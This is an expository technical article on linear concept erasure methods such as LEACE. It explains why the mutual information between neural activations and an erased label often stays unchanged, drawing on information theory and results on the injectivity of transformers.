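# Why Mutual Information Barely Changes When a Concept Is Linearly Erased from Neural Activations

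## Linear concept erasure and mutual information: the basic ideas

Linear concept erasure edits a neural network's activations so that a linear classifier cannot use them to predict a chosen property of the input, such as a person's gender. For a property with two values, the edit removes a single direction out of hundreds or thousands. Mutual information, information theory's standard measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, often stays the same after this edit. If the activations carried one full bit about gender before the edit, they can still carry one full bit after it. This need not mean there is a bug in the eraser or the measurement, because mutual information also includes nonlinear relationships, which a linear classifier cannot use.

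### What people erase, and why

For a given input, each layer of a neural network computes a vector of $d$ real numbers called the activation, $X$, also known as an embedding or representation. *MANCE* (2026), a paper on erasing what linear methods leave behind, lists $d = 768$ for the image encoder CLIP and values from 896 to 5376 for thirteen language models. The concept label, $Z$, is a discrete property of the input to be removed from the activations. When an input is drawn at random from a dataset, $X$ and $Z$ are random variables, so one can ask how well $X$ predicts $Z$. A linear eraser is a map $r(x) = Px + b$, where $P$ is a matrix and $b$ is a constant vector, that stops linear classifiers from predicting $Z$.

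One motive for erasing a concept is fairness. Belrose and colleagues introduced the eraser LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) in *LEACE* (2023). They fed short biographies to the language model BERT, erased gender from its last-layer activations, and had a classifier predict each person's profession. Erasure lowered accuracy from 79.3% to 77.3%, and it lowered the typical gap between women and men in how often the classifier identified their profession correctly from 0.198 to 0.084. But when they refitted the classifier on the erased activations, the gap rose to 0.158, which undid about two thirds of the gain. Part of the reason is probably that the eraser equalises the average activations of women and men over the whole population. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that even after such erasure, a concept can stay linearly decodable among people who share a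 task label (here, a profession).

He and colleagues care about privacy. Hospitals may share activations computed from chest X-rays instead of the images, and a recipient allowed to detect a collapsed lung should not also learn which patients had a chest tube.

The last main use of concept erasure is to test what a model relies on. Researchers delete a concept partway through the network's computation, let the rest run, and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Belrose and colleagues erased part of speech (noun, verb and so on) at every layer of the language model LLaMA 7B, and its prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Deleting random subspaces of the same size left the loss at 0.69. They took this as strong evidence that language models rely heavily on linearly encoded part-of-speech information.

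Belrose and colleagues justify the method by arguing that a model can't use a concept unless its activations have significant mutual information with that concept. But linear erasure only reduces a lower bound on mutual information, the part a linear predictor can extract (an instance of what the literature calls usable information). If the full mutual information hasn't changed, the necessary condition for use still holds. Belrose and colleagues say that one can infer from erasure that the model can't use the concept if the family of predictors is expressive enough relative to the model, but a deep network is much more expressive than a linear classifier.

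### Linear guardedness and the equal-means theorem

Belrose and colleagues define what it means for a linear classifier to be unable to predict $Z$. They consider every predictor of the form $\eta(x) = b + Ax$, where $b$ is a constant vector and $A$ is a matrix of weights, and every loss that is nonnegative and convex in the prediction. Convexity means that the loss of an average prediction never exceeds the average of the losses. Log loss and squared error meet both conditions. Activations linearly guard $Z$ if, under every such loss, no choice of $A$ and $b$ achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant prediction.

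They prove that linear guardedness holds exactly when every class has the same mean activation, that is, when $E[X \mid Z=i] = E[X]$ for each class $i$.

To get from equal means to guardedness, take any linear predictor. Within class $i$, Jensen's inequality (which is convexity applied to an expectation) gives

$$E[L(\eta(X), i) \mid Z=i] \;\ge\; L\big(b + A\,E[X \mid Z=i],\; i\big).$$

If all the classes share the mean $\mu$, the right-hand side is $L(b + A\mu, i)$, where $b + A\mu$ is the same vector for every class. Averaged over the classes, the linear predictor therefore does no better than the constant predictor that always outputs $b + A\mu$, and so no better than the best constant predictor.

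The converse needs only the log loss, and for a two-valued label it is a line of calculus. Let $p$ be the probability that $Z=1$, and let $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ be the two class means. The best constant guess assigns probability $p$ to $Z=1$. Now give a logistic classifier a small weight vector $w$ on top of that guess. The gradient of the expected loss at $w=0$ is

$$E[(p - Z)X] = -p(1-p)(\mu_1 - \mu_0).$$

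If the means differ, this isn't zero, and a small step in the direction $\mu_1 - \mu_0$ lowers the loss. So guardedness requires the means to be equal.

That gradient is, up to its sign, the covariance between $X$ and $Z$, so a third way to state the condition is that this covariance is zero. *MidSteer* (2026) starts from the covariance form to extend erasure theory to steering, the practice of pushing a generative model's activations towards or away from a concept.

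The theorem covers convex losses, and accuracy isn't one, so *MANCE* slightly overstates the result when it describes LEACE as leaving no linear classifier above majority-class accuracy. Suppose one coordinate of the activation is always 0 in class 0, while in class 1 it is −1 with probability 0.9 and 9 with probability 0.1. Both means are 0, but the rule "class 1 if the coordinate is below −0.5" is right 95% of the time when the classes are equally common. Logistic regression doesn't produce this rule because its best fit to this coordinate is a constant. Classifiers trained in the usual way fall to chance for the same reason. He and colleagues make a similar point about AUROC, a measure of how well a score ranks one class above the other. They note that equal means don't make every linear score uninformative, and that guardedness on the sample used to fit the eraser doesn't automatically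 carry over to new data.

### The LEACE formula

Applying $r(x) = Px + b$ multiplies the covariance with $Z$ by $P$, so an eraser works exactly when $P\,\mathrm{Cov}(X,Z) = 0$. For a two-valued label, $\mathrm{Cov}(X,Z) = p(1-p)\delta$, where $\delta = \mu_1 - \mu_0$ is the difference between the class means. Every successful linear eraser must therefore map $\delta$ to zero. Among the directions in which the data vary, LEACE maps only the line through $\delta$ to zero, and this line is called the deleted direction.

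The condition on its own leaves a lot of freedom. Sending every activation to the same point would satisfy it. LEACE is the eraser with the smallest mean squared change, $E\|r(X) - X\|^2$. Write $\mu$ for the overall mean and $\Sigma$ for the covariance matrix of $X$. Then

$$r(x) = x - W^{+} Q\, W (x - \mu), \qquad W = (\Sigma^{1/2})^{+},$$

where the plus sign marks the pseudoinverse (the ordinary inverse, when there is one) and $Q$ is the orthogonal projection onto the line through $W\delta$. Geometrically there are three steps:

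1. Whiten. Subtract the mean and multiply by $W$, so that the cloud of activations has equal variance in all directions and no correlations.
2. Project. Remove the component along $W\delta$.
3. Unwhiten. Undo the multiplication and put the mean back.

When $\Sigma$ is invertible and the label has two values, the whole thing collapses to

$$r(x) = x - \frac{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta}\;\delta.$$

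The fraction in this version is a single number, proportional to the difference between the least-squares linear prediction of $Z$ from $x$ and the average of that prediction. LEACE moves each activation along $\delta$ until the prediction is the same for all of them.

An older method, mean projection, skips the whitening and projects each point perpendicularly along $\delta$. It also achieves guardedness, but it moves the activations further than necessary. Belrose and colleagues give an example with two coordinates. The first coordinate, $X_1$, and the label $Z$ are independent fair coin flips with values ±1, and the second coordinate is $X_2 = X_1 + Z$. The class means differ only in the second coordinate. Perpendicular projection sets $X_2$ to zero, at a mean squared change of 2. LEACE replaces $X_2$ with $X_1$, the best estimate of what $X_2$ would have been without the label, at a mean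 squared change of 1.

On real networks the difference can be large. In the part-of-speech experiment, SAL, an eraser that uses an orthogonal projection and has no constant term, raised LLaMA 7B's loss to 3.24 bits per byte, compared with 1.73 for LEACE. Both erasers prevent linear classifiers from recovering the part-of-speech label. Belrose and colleagues point out that if they had used only SAL, they would have overestimated how much the model depends on part of speech.

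### What "rank one" refers to

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in its output. Papers often describe LEACE as "rank one", which is easy to misread. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) calls the eraser for a single numerical target a "rank-1 affine map" and later a "rank-1 projection", and Belrose and colleagues label their gender eraser "rank 1".

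In all these cases, the deleted part, $I - P$, has rank one, and the eraser $P$ has rank $d - 1$. With $d = 768$, the erased activations can still vary in 767 dimensions. A rank-one projection would map every activation onto a line and keep only one number per input, so anyone who pictures the eraser that way will find it surprising that the mutual information is unchanged.

A label with $k$ values has at most $k - 1$ independent differences between class means, so LEACE needs to remove at most $k - 1$ dimensions. For 18 part-of-speech tags, it lowered the rank of BERT's activations by 17. INLP, an earlier method, repeatedly trains a classifier and deletes the directions it uses. After 20 rounds, INLP had removed 360 dimensions, and a linear classifier could still predict the tags better than always guessing the most common one.

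The astronomy study also showed how much of an erased quantity a network can recover from the surviving dimensions. Within one attention sub-layer (the component that mixes information between positions in the input), the quantity was again nearly as linearly decodable as without erasure. However, the guarantee in that experiment applied to the average over positions, not to each position's activation, so some of the quantity may have remained in linear form. We also can't tell from the measurements whether the network recomputed the old representation or built a different one.

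### Entropy and mutual information in bits

The entropy of a label measures how uncertain it is before anyone sees a clue:

$$H(Z) = -\sum_z P(z)\log_2 P(z).$$

A label that splits the population evenly in two has an entropy of 1 bit. A label with one certain value has an entropy of 0. The conditional entropy $H(Z \mid X)$ is the uncertainty that remains, on average, once $X$ is known: for each value of $X$, take the entropy of $Z$ among the inputs with that value, then average. Mutual information is the reduction,

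$$I(X;Z) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid X).$$

The conditional entropy uses the true conditional probabilities, even if they are a complicated function of $X$ that nobody can compute. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Information measures* proves that mutual information is zero exactly when the two quantities are independent, and that applying a one-to-one function to $X$ does not change the mutual information. By the data processing inequality, no function of $X$ can increase it.

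A small example helps to fix the scale. MacKay, in *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms*, uses a faulty disk drive that flips each stored bit with probability 0.1. Let $Z$ be an evenly split label and let the clue $C$ be the bit read back. Whatever the clue, the label differs from it with probability 0.1, so

$$H(Z \mid C) = 0.1\log_2\tfrac{1}{0.1} + 0.9\log_2\tfrac{1}{0.9} \approx 0.469 \text{ bits},$$

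and $I(C;Z) \approx 0.531$ bits. A clue that is right nine times in ten removes only a little over half of the uncertainty.

Now add a second clue, $C'$, from another drive with the same error rate and independent errors. Alone it is also worth 0.531 bits. Conditional mutual information measures what it adds for someone who already has the first clue:

$$I(C';Z \mid C) = H(Z \mid C) - H(Z \mid C, C').$$

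The clues agree 82% of the time, and then the label matches them with probability about 0.988. The other 18% of the time they disagree, so their evidence cancels and a full bit of uncertainty about the label remains. Averaging gives $H(Z \mid C,C') \approx 0.258$ bits, so the second clue adds about 0.211 bits. If $C'$ were a copy of $C$, it would add nothing. In general, the chain rule gives the total information from both clues as $I(C,C';Z) = I(C;Z) + I(C';Z \mid C)$, where the last term is what the second clue adds to the first.

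Full independence is a stricter target for erasure than equal means. *MUtE* (2026) adopts this target, requiring $I(f(X);Z) = 0$ for an erasing map $f$, and observes that a map sending every activation to the same constant would meet it, so a usable method also has to preserve everything else. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, start from zero mutual information as the natural meaning of "not predictable" but adopt a weaker condition because they study linear predictors. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) uses mutual information because a nonlinear adversary can still retrieve a linearly erased concept.

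A figure in Ravfogel and colleagues, with four clusters of activations, one in each quadrant of a plane, shows how far apart the two standards can be. In a simplified version, each cluster is a single point and the four points are equally likely. The points (1, 1) and (−1, −1) have label 1, and (1, −1) and (−1, 1) have label 0. Both class means are at the origin, so the data are linearly guarded and LEACE would not change them. But the two coordinates together determine the label, so $I(X;Z)$ is 1 bit, the maximum for a binary label. Either coordinate alone provides 0 bits about the label, but once the first is known, the second provides the whole bit.

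In the LEACE example with $X_2 = X_1 + Z$, by contrast, erasure reduces the mutual information from 1 bit to 0. Before erasure, the activation determines the label, since $Z = X_2 - X_1$. Erasure maps (1, 2) and (1, 0), which have opposite labels, to the same point, (1, 1).

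## What a linear eraser can do to mutual information

In the example with four points, the activations were already linearly guarded and carried a full bit of information about the label. In the example with $X_2 = X_1 + Z$, LEACE reduced the mutual information from 1 bit to 0. The loss depends on which activations the eraser merges, or sends to the same point. A linear eraser can never add information about the label, and it removes some only when it merges activations that give different probabilities for the label.

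### The data processing inequality

Let $f$ be any function that takes an activation and returns a vector. Someone who already has $X$ learns nothing new from $f(X)$, because they could work it out themselves, so $I(f(X);Z \mid X) = 0$. The chain rule splits the information in the pair $(X, f(X))$ in two ways, depending on which member comes first:

$$I(X;Z) + I(f(X);Z \mid X) \;=\; I(f(X);Z) + I(X;Z \mid f(X)).$$

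The second term on the left is zero, which leaves

$$I(X;Z) = I(f(X);Z) + I(X;Z \mid f(X)).$$

Conditional mutual information is an average of ordinary mutual informations, one for each value of $f(X)$, so it can't be negative. Therefore $I(f(X);Z) \le I(X;Z)$, which is the data processing inequality. The proof in the MIT OpenCourseWare notes uses the same chain rule and also covers maps that add random noise.

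The inequality requires $f$ to depend only on $X$. Suppose the activation is a single number, 0 or 1, and the two classes are equally common. In class 0 the two values are equally likely, and in class 1 the value is 1 with probability 0.75. $X$ then carries about 0.05 bits about the label. Subtracting the mean of its own class from each activation makes both class means 0, so the result is linearly guarded. But class 0 now has the values −0.5 and 0.5, while class 1 has −0.75 and 0.25, so the activation determines the label and the mutual information rises to 1 bit. This edit uses the label of each input, so the inequality doesn't apply to it. A linear eraser applies the same $P$ and $b$ to every input, whatever its label, so it can't increase the mutual information.

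### Maps that lose nothing

The inequality gives $I(f(X);Z) \le I(X;Z)$. If $f$ has an inverse $g$, then $X = g(f(X))$ is also a function of $f(X)$, so $I(X;Z) \le I(f(X);Z)$ and the two quantities are equal. Rotating the activations, stretching them or changing the coordinate system therefore does not change their mutual information with $Z$.

A linear eraser has no inverse on the whole space, since it sends an entire line of vectors to zero. But the backwards step only needs to recover activations that actually occur. If $f$ is one-to-one on the support of $X$, each output that occurs comes from exactly one activation, so we can define $g$ on those outputs alone. Then $g(f(X)) = X$, and the backwards inequality still holds. For example, the map $(x_1, x_2) \mapsto (x_1, 0)$ collapses each vertical line in the plane to a point. If the only activations are (0, 5), (1, 2) and (2, 7), the map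 loses no information, because no two of them lie on the same vertical line.

With continuous data, $g$ could be too irregular for probability theory to handle. *Beyond Normal* (Czyż, Grabowski and colleagues, 2023) shows that this is not a problem for continuous one-to-one maps, which include all one-to-one linear maps. It defines mutual information by cutting the space of activations into finitely many cells, computing a sum from the probabilities of the cells and labels, and taking the least upper bound of that sum over all ways of cutting. A one-to-one map carries each cell to a new cell with the same probabilities, and the rest of the output space has probability zero. The sum stays the same because it depends only on these probabilities, not on where the cells are. The paper uses this invariance to build test problems where the mutual information is known, for instance by rolling a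 one-dimensional variable up into a spiral.

### The exact loss

The data processing inequality came from an equation, and that equation also gives the size of the loss. Adding the constant $b$ is invertible, so it is enough to look at $PX$:

$$I(X;Z) - I(PX;Z) = I(X;Z \mid PX).$$

The loss is the information about the label $Z$ that the original activation $X$ provides beyond the erased activation $PX$. If $P$ deletes a single direction, two activations with the same $PX$ can differ only in their position $T$ along that direction, so the loss is $I(T;Z \mid PX)$.

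This loss can be much smaller than $I(T;Z)$, the information $T$ alone carries about $Z$. Suppose the two disk drives from the earlier example are the two coordinates of an activation. Each coordinate alone carries 0.531 bits, but deleting one loses only 0.211 bits because the other supplies the rest. The loss can also be larger than $I(T;Z)$. In the four-point example, each coordinate alone carries 0 bits, but deleting either one removes the whole bit. So how well the deleted coordinate predicts the label doesn't determine how much information the deletion removes.

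Suppose an eraser merges two equally likely activations. An observer who sees only the merged point must assign the label the average of its probabilities at the two original activations. Entropy is a concave function of probability, so the entropy at this average is at least as large as the average entropy before the merger. The difference is the information about the label that is lost in the merger.

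| Probability of $Z=1$ at the two activations | Probability after merging | Loss in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.091 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.531 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

These losses apply to the inputs in the merged pair. If the pair makes up 1% of all inputs and the eraser merges nothing else, even the loss in the last row reduces the overall mutual information by only 0.01 bits.

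Entropy is strictly concave, so the loss is zero only in cases like the top row. The general condition for $I(PX;Z) = I(X;Z)$ is that whenever the eraser merges activations, they all give the same probabilities for $Z$ (with exceptions allowed only on a set of probability zero). Statisticians then call $PX$ a sufficient statistic for $Z$. A map that is one-to-one on the support meets the condition trivially, but an eraser can also merge a great many activations without losing anything. Let $Z$ be 0 or 1, let $N$ be continuous noise, let $S$ be a random sign, and take

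$$X_1 = Z + N, \qquad X_2 = SZ,$$

with $N$, $S$ and $Z$ independent. The class means differ only in the first coordinate, and the two coordinates are uncorrelated, so LEACE replaces $X_1$ with its mean. That merges infinitely many activations. Yet $X_2$ is 0 in class 0 and ±1 in class 1, so activations from different classes never meet and the full bit survives. A linear classifier can't use $X_2$, since its mean is 0 in both classes.

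At the other extreme, an eraser removes all the mutual information only if $PX$ has the same distribution in every class, which is the condition *MUtE* imposes. This requires the classes to match in their variances, correlations and every other statistic, as well as in their means.

### Why deleting one dimension can be a large loss

Deleting one dimension out of 4096 can remove all the information the activations carry about a label. Suppose the first coordinate equals the label and the other 4095 are independent noise. LEACE deletes the first coordinate, and the mutual information falls from 1 bit to 0. Deleting the other 4095 coordinates instead would leave it at 1 bit.

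A two-valued label holds at most one bit, and the binary digits of a single real number could store any number of such labels. The only general upper bound on the information lost is therefore the information that was there to begin with, which is at most $H(Z)$. The remaining dimensions reduce this loss only if they also carry information about the label, which depends on how the data are distributed.

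The smallest example needs two dimensions and two points. Let the activation be (0, 0) for every input in class 0 and (1, 1) for every input in class 1, with the classes equally common. The activation determines the label, so $I(X;Z) = 1$ bit. There are two natural ways to delete one dimension:

- Deleting the first coordinate gives (0, 0) and (0, 1). The points are still distinct, so the mutual information is still 1 bit.
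- Deleting the mean difference, $\delta = (1, 1)$, sends both classes to the same point. That point is (0, 0) under the perpendicular projection and (½, ½) under LEACE, which keeps the overall mean in place. The mutual information is 0 bits.

Both maps delete one of two dimensions, but they merge different pairs of points. A linear map sends $x$ and $x'$ to the same point exactly when it sends $x - x'$ to zero. The two activations differ by (1, 1), which is the direction the second map deletes, so only the second map merges them.

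Deleting the first coordinate doesn't erase the concept, though, because the class means still differ and a linear classifier can still separate the classes perfectly. When each class occupies a single point, the difference between the points is also the difference between the means, so any linear eraser that equalises the means must merge the classes. In that case, linear guardedness is as strict as full independence. Real classes are spread over many activations, so a line in the direction $\delta$ rarely passes through two activations.

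The second deletion also meets a stricter standard than independence. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) aims for an erased representation that is independent of the concept but lets a decoder rebuild the input when given the concept's value. Here the erased activation is a constant, and the label alone is enough to restore (0, 0) or (1, 1), so the eraser has removed only the label.

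### Shrinking a direction is different from deleting it

Suppose we shrink the activations along the mean difference by a factor of 100 instead of deleting it. In the two-point example, shrinking towards the mean moves (0, 0) to (0.495, 0.495) and (1, 1) to (0.505, 0.505). The classes are now much closer together, but the map is invertible, since stretching by 100 along the same direction restores the original points. The mutual information is therefore still 1 bit, and it stays at 1 bit for every scaling factor except zero, where it drops to 0.

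Refitted linear predictors behave in the same way. A classifier can multiply its weight along the shrunken direction by 100 and make the same predictions as before. The class means still differ, by a hundredth of the original amount, so the activations aren't linearly guarded. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026), a paper on how networks suppress features that share directions, points out that multiplying a readout by a positive constant leaves its AUROC unchanged. However, a classifier with fixed weights and threshold may respond very differently to the shrunken activations, and so may the later layers of a network.

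Some measures of dependence do change when activations are shrunk. One is HSIC (the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion), which checks whether inputs with similar activations tend to have similar labels, using functions called kernels to define "similar". *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* contrasts it with mutual information. With suitable kernels, both are zero exactly when the two variables are independent, but HSIC also depends on the kernel's geometry and width. In the two-point example, with a Gaussian kernel of width 1 on the activations and a kernel on the labels that is 1 for equal labels and 0 otherwise, HSIC is about 0.158 before the shrinking and 0.000025 after. Someone using HSIC with that fixed width would conclude that the concept was nearly gone, although a perfect predictor could still identify every label.

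Adding a constant vector to every activation is an even simpler case, since subtracting the vector undoes it. Steering methods often add such a vector. This may change the model's output a great deal, but it leaves the mutual information between that layer's activations and any label unchanged.

An eraser that is supposed to reduce mutual information must therefore merge distinct activations. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) learns linear projections that are "non-invertible by design" and meant to keep both linear and nonlinear predictors from recovering the concept. Being non-invertible is necessary for reducing mutual information but not sufficient, since LEACE is also non-invertible and can still leave the full bit in place.

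### Erasers with the same deleted direction

LEACE moves the activations less than perpendicular projection does, which might suggest that it preserves more information. In Shannon's sense the two tie exactly.

A projection is a linear map that has no further effect when applied again. Perpendicular projection moves each point at a right angle to the subspace where it lands. LEACE is in general an oblique projection, which moves points at a slant. Let $P_A$ and $P_B$ be two projections with the same deleted direction, or more generally the same kernel, the set of vectors that a map sends to zero. For any activation $x$, the difference $x - P_A x$ lies in the kernel of $P_A$, because applying $P_A$ to it gives $P_A x - P_A x = 0$. It therefore lies in the kernel of $P_B$ too, and

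$$P_B x = P_B(P_A x).$$

So one can compute the output of $P_B$ from the output of $P_A$. Swapping the letters shows that one can also go back. By the data processing inequality, neither output carries more information about $Z$ than the other:

$$I(P_A X;Z) = I(P_B X;Z).$$

The constants that the erasers add do not affect this result. The argument holds for any variable $Z$, not only the erased label, so the two outputs also carry the same information about, for example, a person's profession or the next word.

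In the example with $X_2 = X_1 + Z$, perpendicular projection turns the activation into $(X_1, 0)$ and LEACE turns it into $(X_1, X_1)$. Each output can easily be computed from the other, and both carry 0 bits about $Z$ and 1 bit about $X_1$.

Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) prove a closely related result in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*. They introduce SPLINCE, an eraser with the same kernel as LEACE that also preserves the covariance between the activations and a chosen task label. They show that if two projections have the same kernel, a model refitted after either one makes identical predictions. This holds for models that depend on the activation only through a weighted sum of its coordinates, such as linear and logistic regression, provided they are refitted without a penalty on large weights (regularisation) and the loss has a unique minimum.

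The theorem is about predictions, not mutual information. However, its proof uses an invertible linear map between the two sets of projected activations. Together with the invariance shown above, this map implies that the mutual information is the same for both sets. Holstege and colleagues also state the result more broadly, saying that all methods that ensure linear guardedness give equal predictions. This holds for the methods they compare, which share a kernel, but not for every method. For example, mapping all activations to one point ensures guardedness but leaves no information for a refitted model to use.

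They name two situations in which projections with the same kernel do lead to different predictions. One is refitting with regularisation, because the penalty depends on how large the weights have to be, and so on how the projection has scaled the data. The other is keeping the original weights, as people usually do with language models. This helps to explain why SAL raised LLaMA 7B's loss more than LEACE did. Given the same activations, SAL and LEACE delete the same subspace and leave the same information. But LLaMA's weights were fixed, and its later layers received activations that SAL had distorted more. (Past the first erased layer the two runs have different activations, so the deleted subspaces can differ as well.)

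*Hidden not Deleted* illustrates with a calculation how much a projection can distort activations without affecting mutual information. Suppose two features contribute to a layer along unit vectors $u$ and $v$, with inner product $\rho$, and a projection deletes $v$. A perpendicular projection shrinks $u$ to length $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$. An oblique projection can leave $u$ intact, but it must then stretch some other vector by a factor of at least $1/\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$. For $\rho = 0.9$, the perpendicular projection shrinks $u$ to length 0.44, and the oblique one stretches some vector by a factor of at least 2.3. Both projections delete the same direction, so they preserve the same mutual information with every label, but a network with fixed weights may perform much better after one than after the other. If $u$ and $v$ lie on the same line, no linear map can delete one and keep the other.

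LEACE deletes only $\delta$, which every successful linear eraser has to delete, so we can compute the output of any other successful linear eraser from LEACE's output, up to a constant. By the data processing inequality, LEACE therefore leaves at least as much mutual information with the label as any other linear eraser that achieves guardedness. This is useful for keeping the rest of the activation intact, but it makes LEACE and the other erasers that delete only $\delta$ the worst successful linear erasers for minimising $I(PX;Z)$.

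## Why activations keep all the label information in the input

An eraser can only remove information that the activations carry in the first place. Let $S$ be the input text, written as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and let $X = f(S)$ be the activation that a network computes from it. The network sees the text but not the label, so the data processing inequality gives $I(X;Z) \le I(S;Z)$. If the network never maps two texts to the same activation, one can in principle work out the text from the activation, and the two sides are equal:

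$$I(X;Z) = I(S;Z).$$

The activation then contains all the information in the text about the label. This is true of any label, even one that nobody would expect a network to represent, such as whether the text contains an even number of commas.

### Real-valued activations without a density

Activations are vectors of real numbers, but for text their distribution is discrete. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda et al., 2020) points out that there are only countably many sentences, and therefore only countably many activations. With a limited context window, the number is finite. For example, a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the size of Mistral-7B's, allows about $10^{90}$ prompts of 20 tokens. All the probability therefore sits on a finite set of points, and no class has a smooth density like a bell curve.

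The difference can change the mutual information a lot. Suppose a network outputs a single number. Take a million texts from each of two equally common classes, and give each text a fixed number drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation 1, centred at −1 for class 0 and at 1 for class 1. A histogram of the two million numbers looks like two overlapping bell curves. If the numbers really had that continuous distribution, they would carry about 0.49 bits about the class, because a value near 0 is about as likely in one class as in the other. But the two million numbers are almost certainly all different, so the exact number identifies the text, and the text identifies the class. The mutual information is 1 bit. (Making use of it may take a lookup table with two million entries.)

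Most points in activation space don't correspond to any text. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) uses this to argue that steering almost surely produces activations that no real prompt could produce.

The network only has to give different texts different activations, and doesn't have to keep all possible vectors apart. Many parts of a transformer discard information when we treat them as functions on real vectors. Layer normalisation, for instance, subtracts the average of a vector's coordinates, so it sends (1, 2, 3) and (2, 3, 4) to the same output. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) says that transformers are not invertible as functions on real vectors, but almost always are on a finite set of inputs, since this only requires as many different outputs as inputs. It also uses a stricter sense of "invertible", which requires that someone could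 feasibly find and compute the inverse.

### The argument from probing

A probe is a classifier trained to predict some property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. Many researchers preferred simple probes because a powerful one might learn the task itself instead of finding what the network had already represented. Pimentel and colleagues argued instead that if the purpose of probing is to measure $I(X;Z)$, researchers should use the best probe available, because $H(Z)$ minus a probe's expected log loss is a lower bound on the mutual information, and a better probe gives a tighter bound.

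They then asked what a perfect probe would find. Their argument concerns BERT, and it starts from the fact that BERT's activations are a function of the sentence. Its main assumption is uniqueness: no two word positions, in the same sentence or in different ones, ever have the same activation. It follows that different sentences have different sequences of activations, so there is an inverse function, $\mathrm{BERT}^{-1}$, that turns the activations back into the sentence. Applying the data processing inequality twice gives

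$$I(S;Z) \;\ge\; I(\mathrm{BERT}(S);Z) \;\ge\; I(\mathrm{BERT}^{-1}(\mathrm{BERT}(S));Z) \;=\; I(S;Z).$$

This is the earlier argument for maps with an inverse, applied to BERT.

Pimentel and colleagues call the uniqueness assumption mild because there are uncountably many vectors and only countably many sentences. They note that even if every activation were drawn at random from a Gaussian distribution, the probability of drawing the same vector twice would be zero. This shows that every sentence could have its own activation, but not that a trained network gives it one. A network whose weights are all zero has the same space of possible activations, and it maps every sentence to a single point. But the assumption is stronger than the conclusion needs, since some sentences can share an activation with little or no loss of information.

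Pimentel and colleagues concluded that if the activations contain exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence does, a perfect probe measures a fact about language, not about BERT. BERT might still change how easily the information can be extracted. They called this "ease of extraction" and argued that it needs its own definition. Counting a probe's layers isn't enough, because a network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function if the layer is wide enough. They left the definition to others and knew of only one possible attempt, the theory of usable information.

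Experiments by Pimentel and colleagues show that a real probe can miss information that a perfect one would find. They trained probes to predict parts of speech in eleven languages, once from BERT's activations and once from fastText vectors, which are the same for a word in every context. Under the uniqueness assumption, a BERT activation determines the word, so it carries at least as much information about the part of speech as the word's fastText vector. Yet the probes' estimate of this information was higher for BERT in only five of the eleven languages. In Turkish, the probe left 0.36 bits of uncertainty about the part of speech with BERT and 0.23 bits with fastText. Pimentel and colleagues attribute these results to the difficulty of learning the relevant functions from a finite training set.

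### Why two prompts almost never collide

For decoder-only transformers, a theorem can replace the uniqueness assumption. In this architecture, which GPT-2 and Llama use, each token position receives information only from itself and earlier positions. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, with probability one, no two different prompts have the same final-layer activation at their last token. The proof assumes a finite vocabulary, a finite context window, at least four embedding dimensions, and initial weights drawn from a distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian. The result still holds after any finite number of gradient-descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

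For example, a network with a single weight $w$ might map an input $x$ to $\tanh(wx)$. It gives the inputs 1 and 2 the same output only if $\tanh(w) = \tanh(2w)$, which happens only at $w = 0$. A weight drawn from a bell curve has probability zero of being exactly 0, so the two outputs almost surely differ.

To extend this to a transformer, Nikolaou and colleagues use the fact that the network is real-analytic in its parameters $\theta$. A function is real-analytic if, near every point, it equals a convergent power series. Polynomials and exponentials are real-analytic, and so are sums, products, compositions and (where the denominator is never zero) quotients of real-analytic functions. Attention, layer normalisation and the usual activation functions are all built from such pieces. Now fix two different prompts $s$ and $s'$, write $r(s;\theta)$ for the last-token activation, and consider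 the squared distance

$$h(\theta) = \|r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta)\|^2.$$

A real-analytic function on the whole parameter space is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, meaning a set with no volume, like a curve in a plane. To rule out the first possibility, we need only one setting of the parameters at which the two prompts have different activations. If the prompts differ in their last token or their length, we can switch off the attention and feed-forward layers and choose embeddings that distinguish them. If they differ only at earlier positions, we can set up a single attention head so that the last position attends almost entirely to the first position where the prompts differ, and copies information about the token there. So the parameters at which $s$ and $s'$ have the same activations form a set of measure zero. There are only finitely many pairs of prompts,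 so the parameters at which at least one pair has the same activations also form a set of measure zero, and the random initial weights lie outside this set with probability one.

Training could still, in principle, push the weights into this set. One gradient-descent step on the loss $L$ maps $\theta$ to $\theta - \eta\nabla L(\theta)$, where $\eta$ is the step size. This step can map a region with positive volume into a set with zero volume only if its Jacobian determinant, the factor by which it locally scales volume, is zero throughout some region. The determinant is real-analytic too, so finding one point where it isn't zero is enough to rule this out. Nikolaou and colleagues use the point where all the parameters are zero. There the determinant is $(1 - \eta^2\|v\|^2)^d$, where $v$ is the difference between a uniform prediction over the vocabulary and the training target. Since the length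 of $v$ is always less than 1, the determinant is positive for any step size between 0 and 1. The weights therefore still have a density after any finite number of steps.

People usually erase concepts at intermediate layers, and the theorem extends to these. The final activation is a function of the activations at all positions in any earlier layer, so two prompts with different final activations must also differ at some position in every earlier layer. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) considers the last token's activation at each layer separately. At a given layer, either every parameter setting gives at least two prompts the same activation, or almost every setting gives all prompts different activations.

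### Searching for collisions

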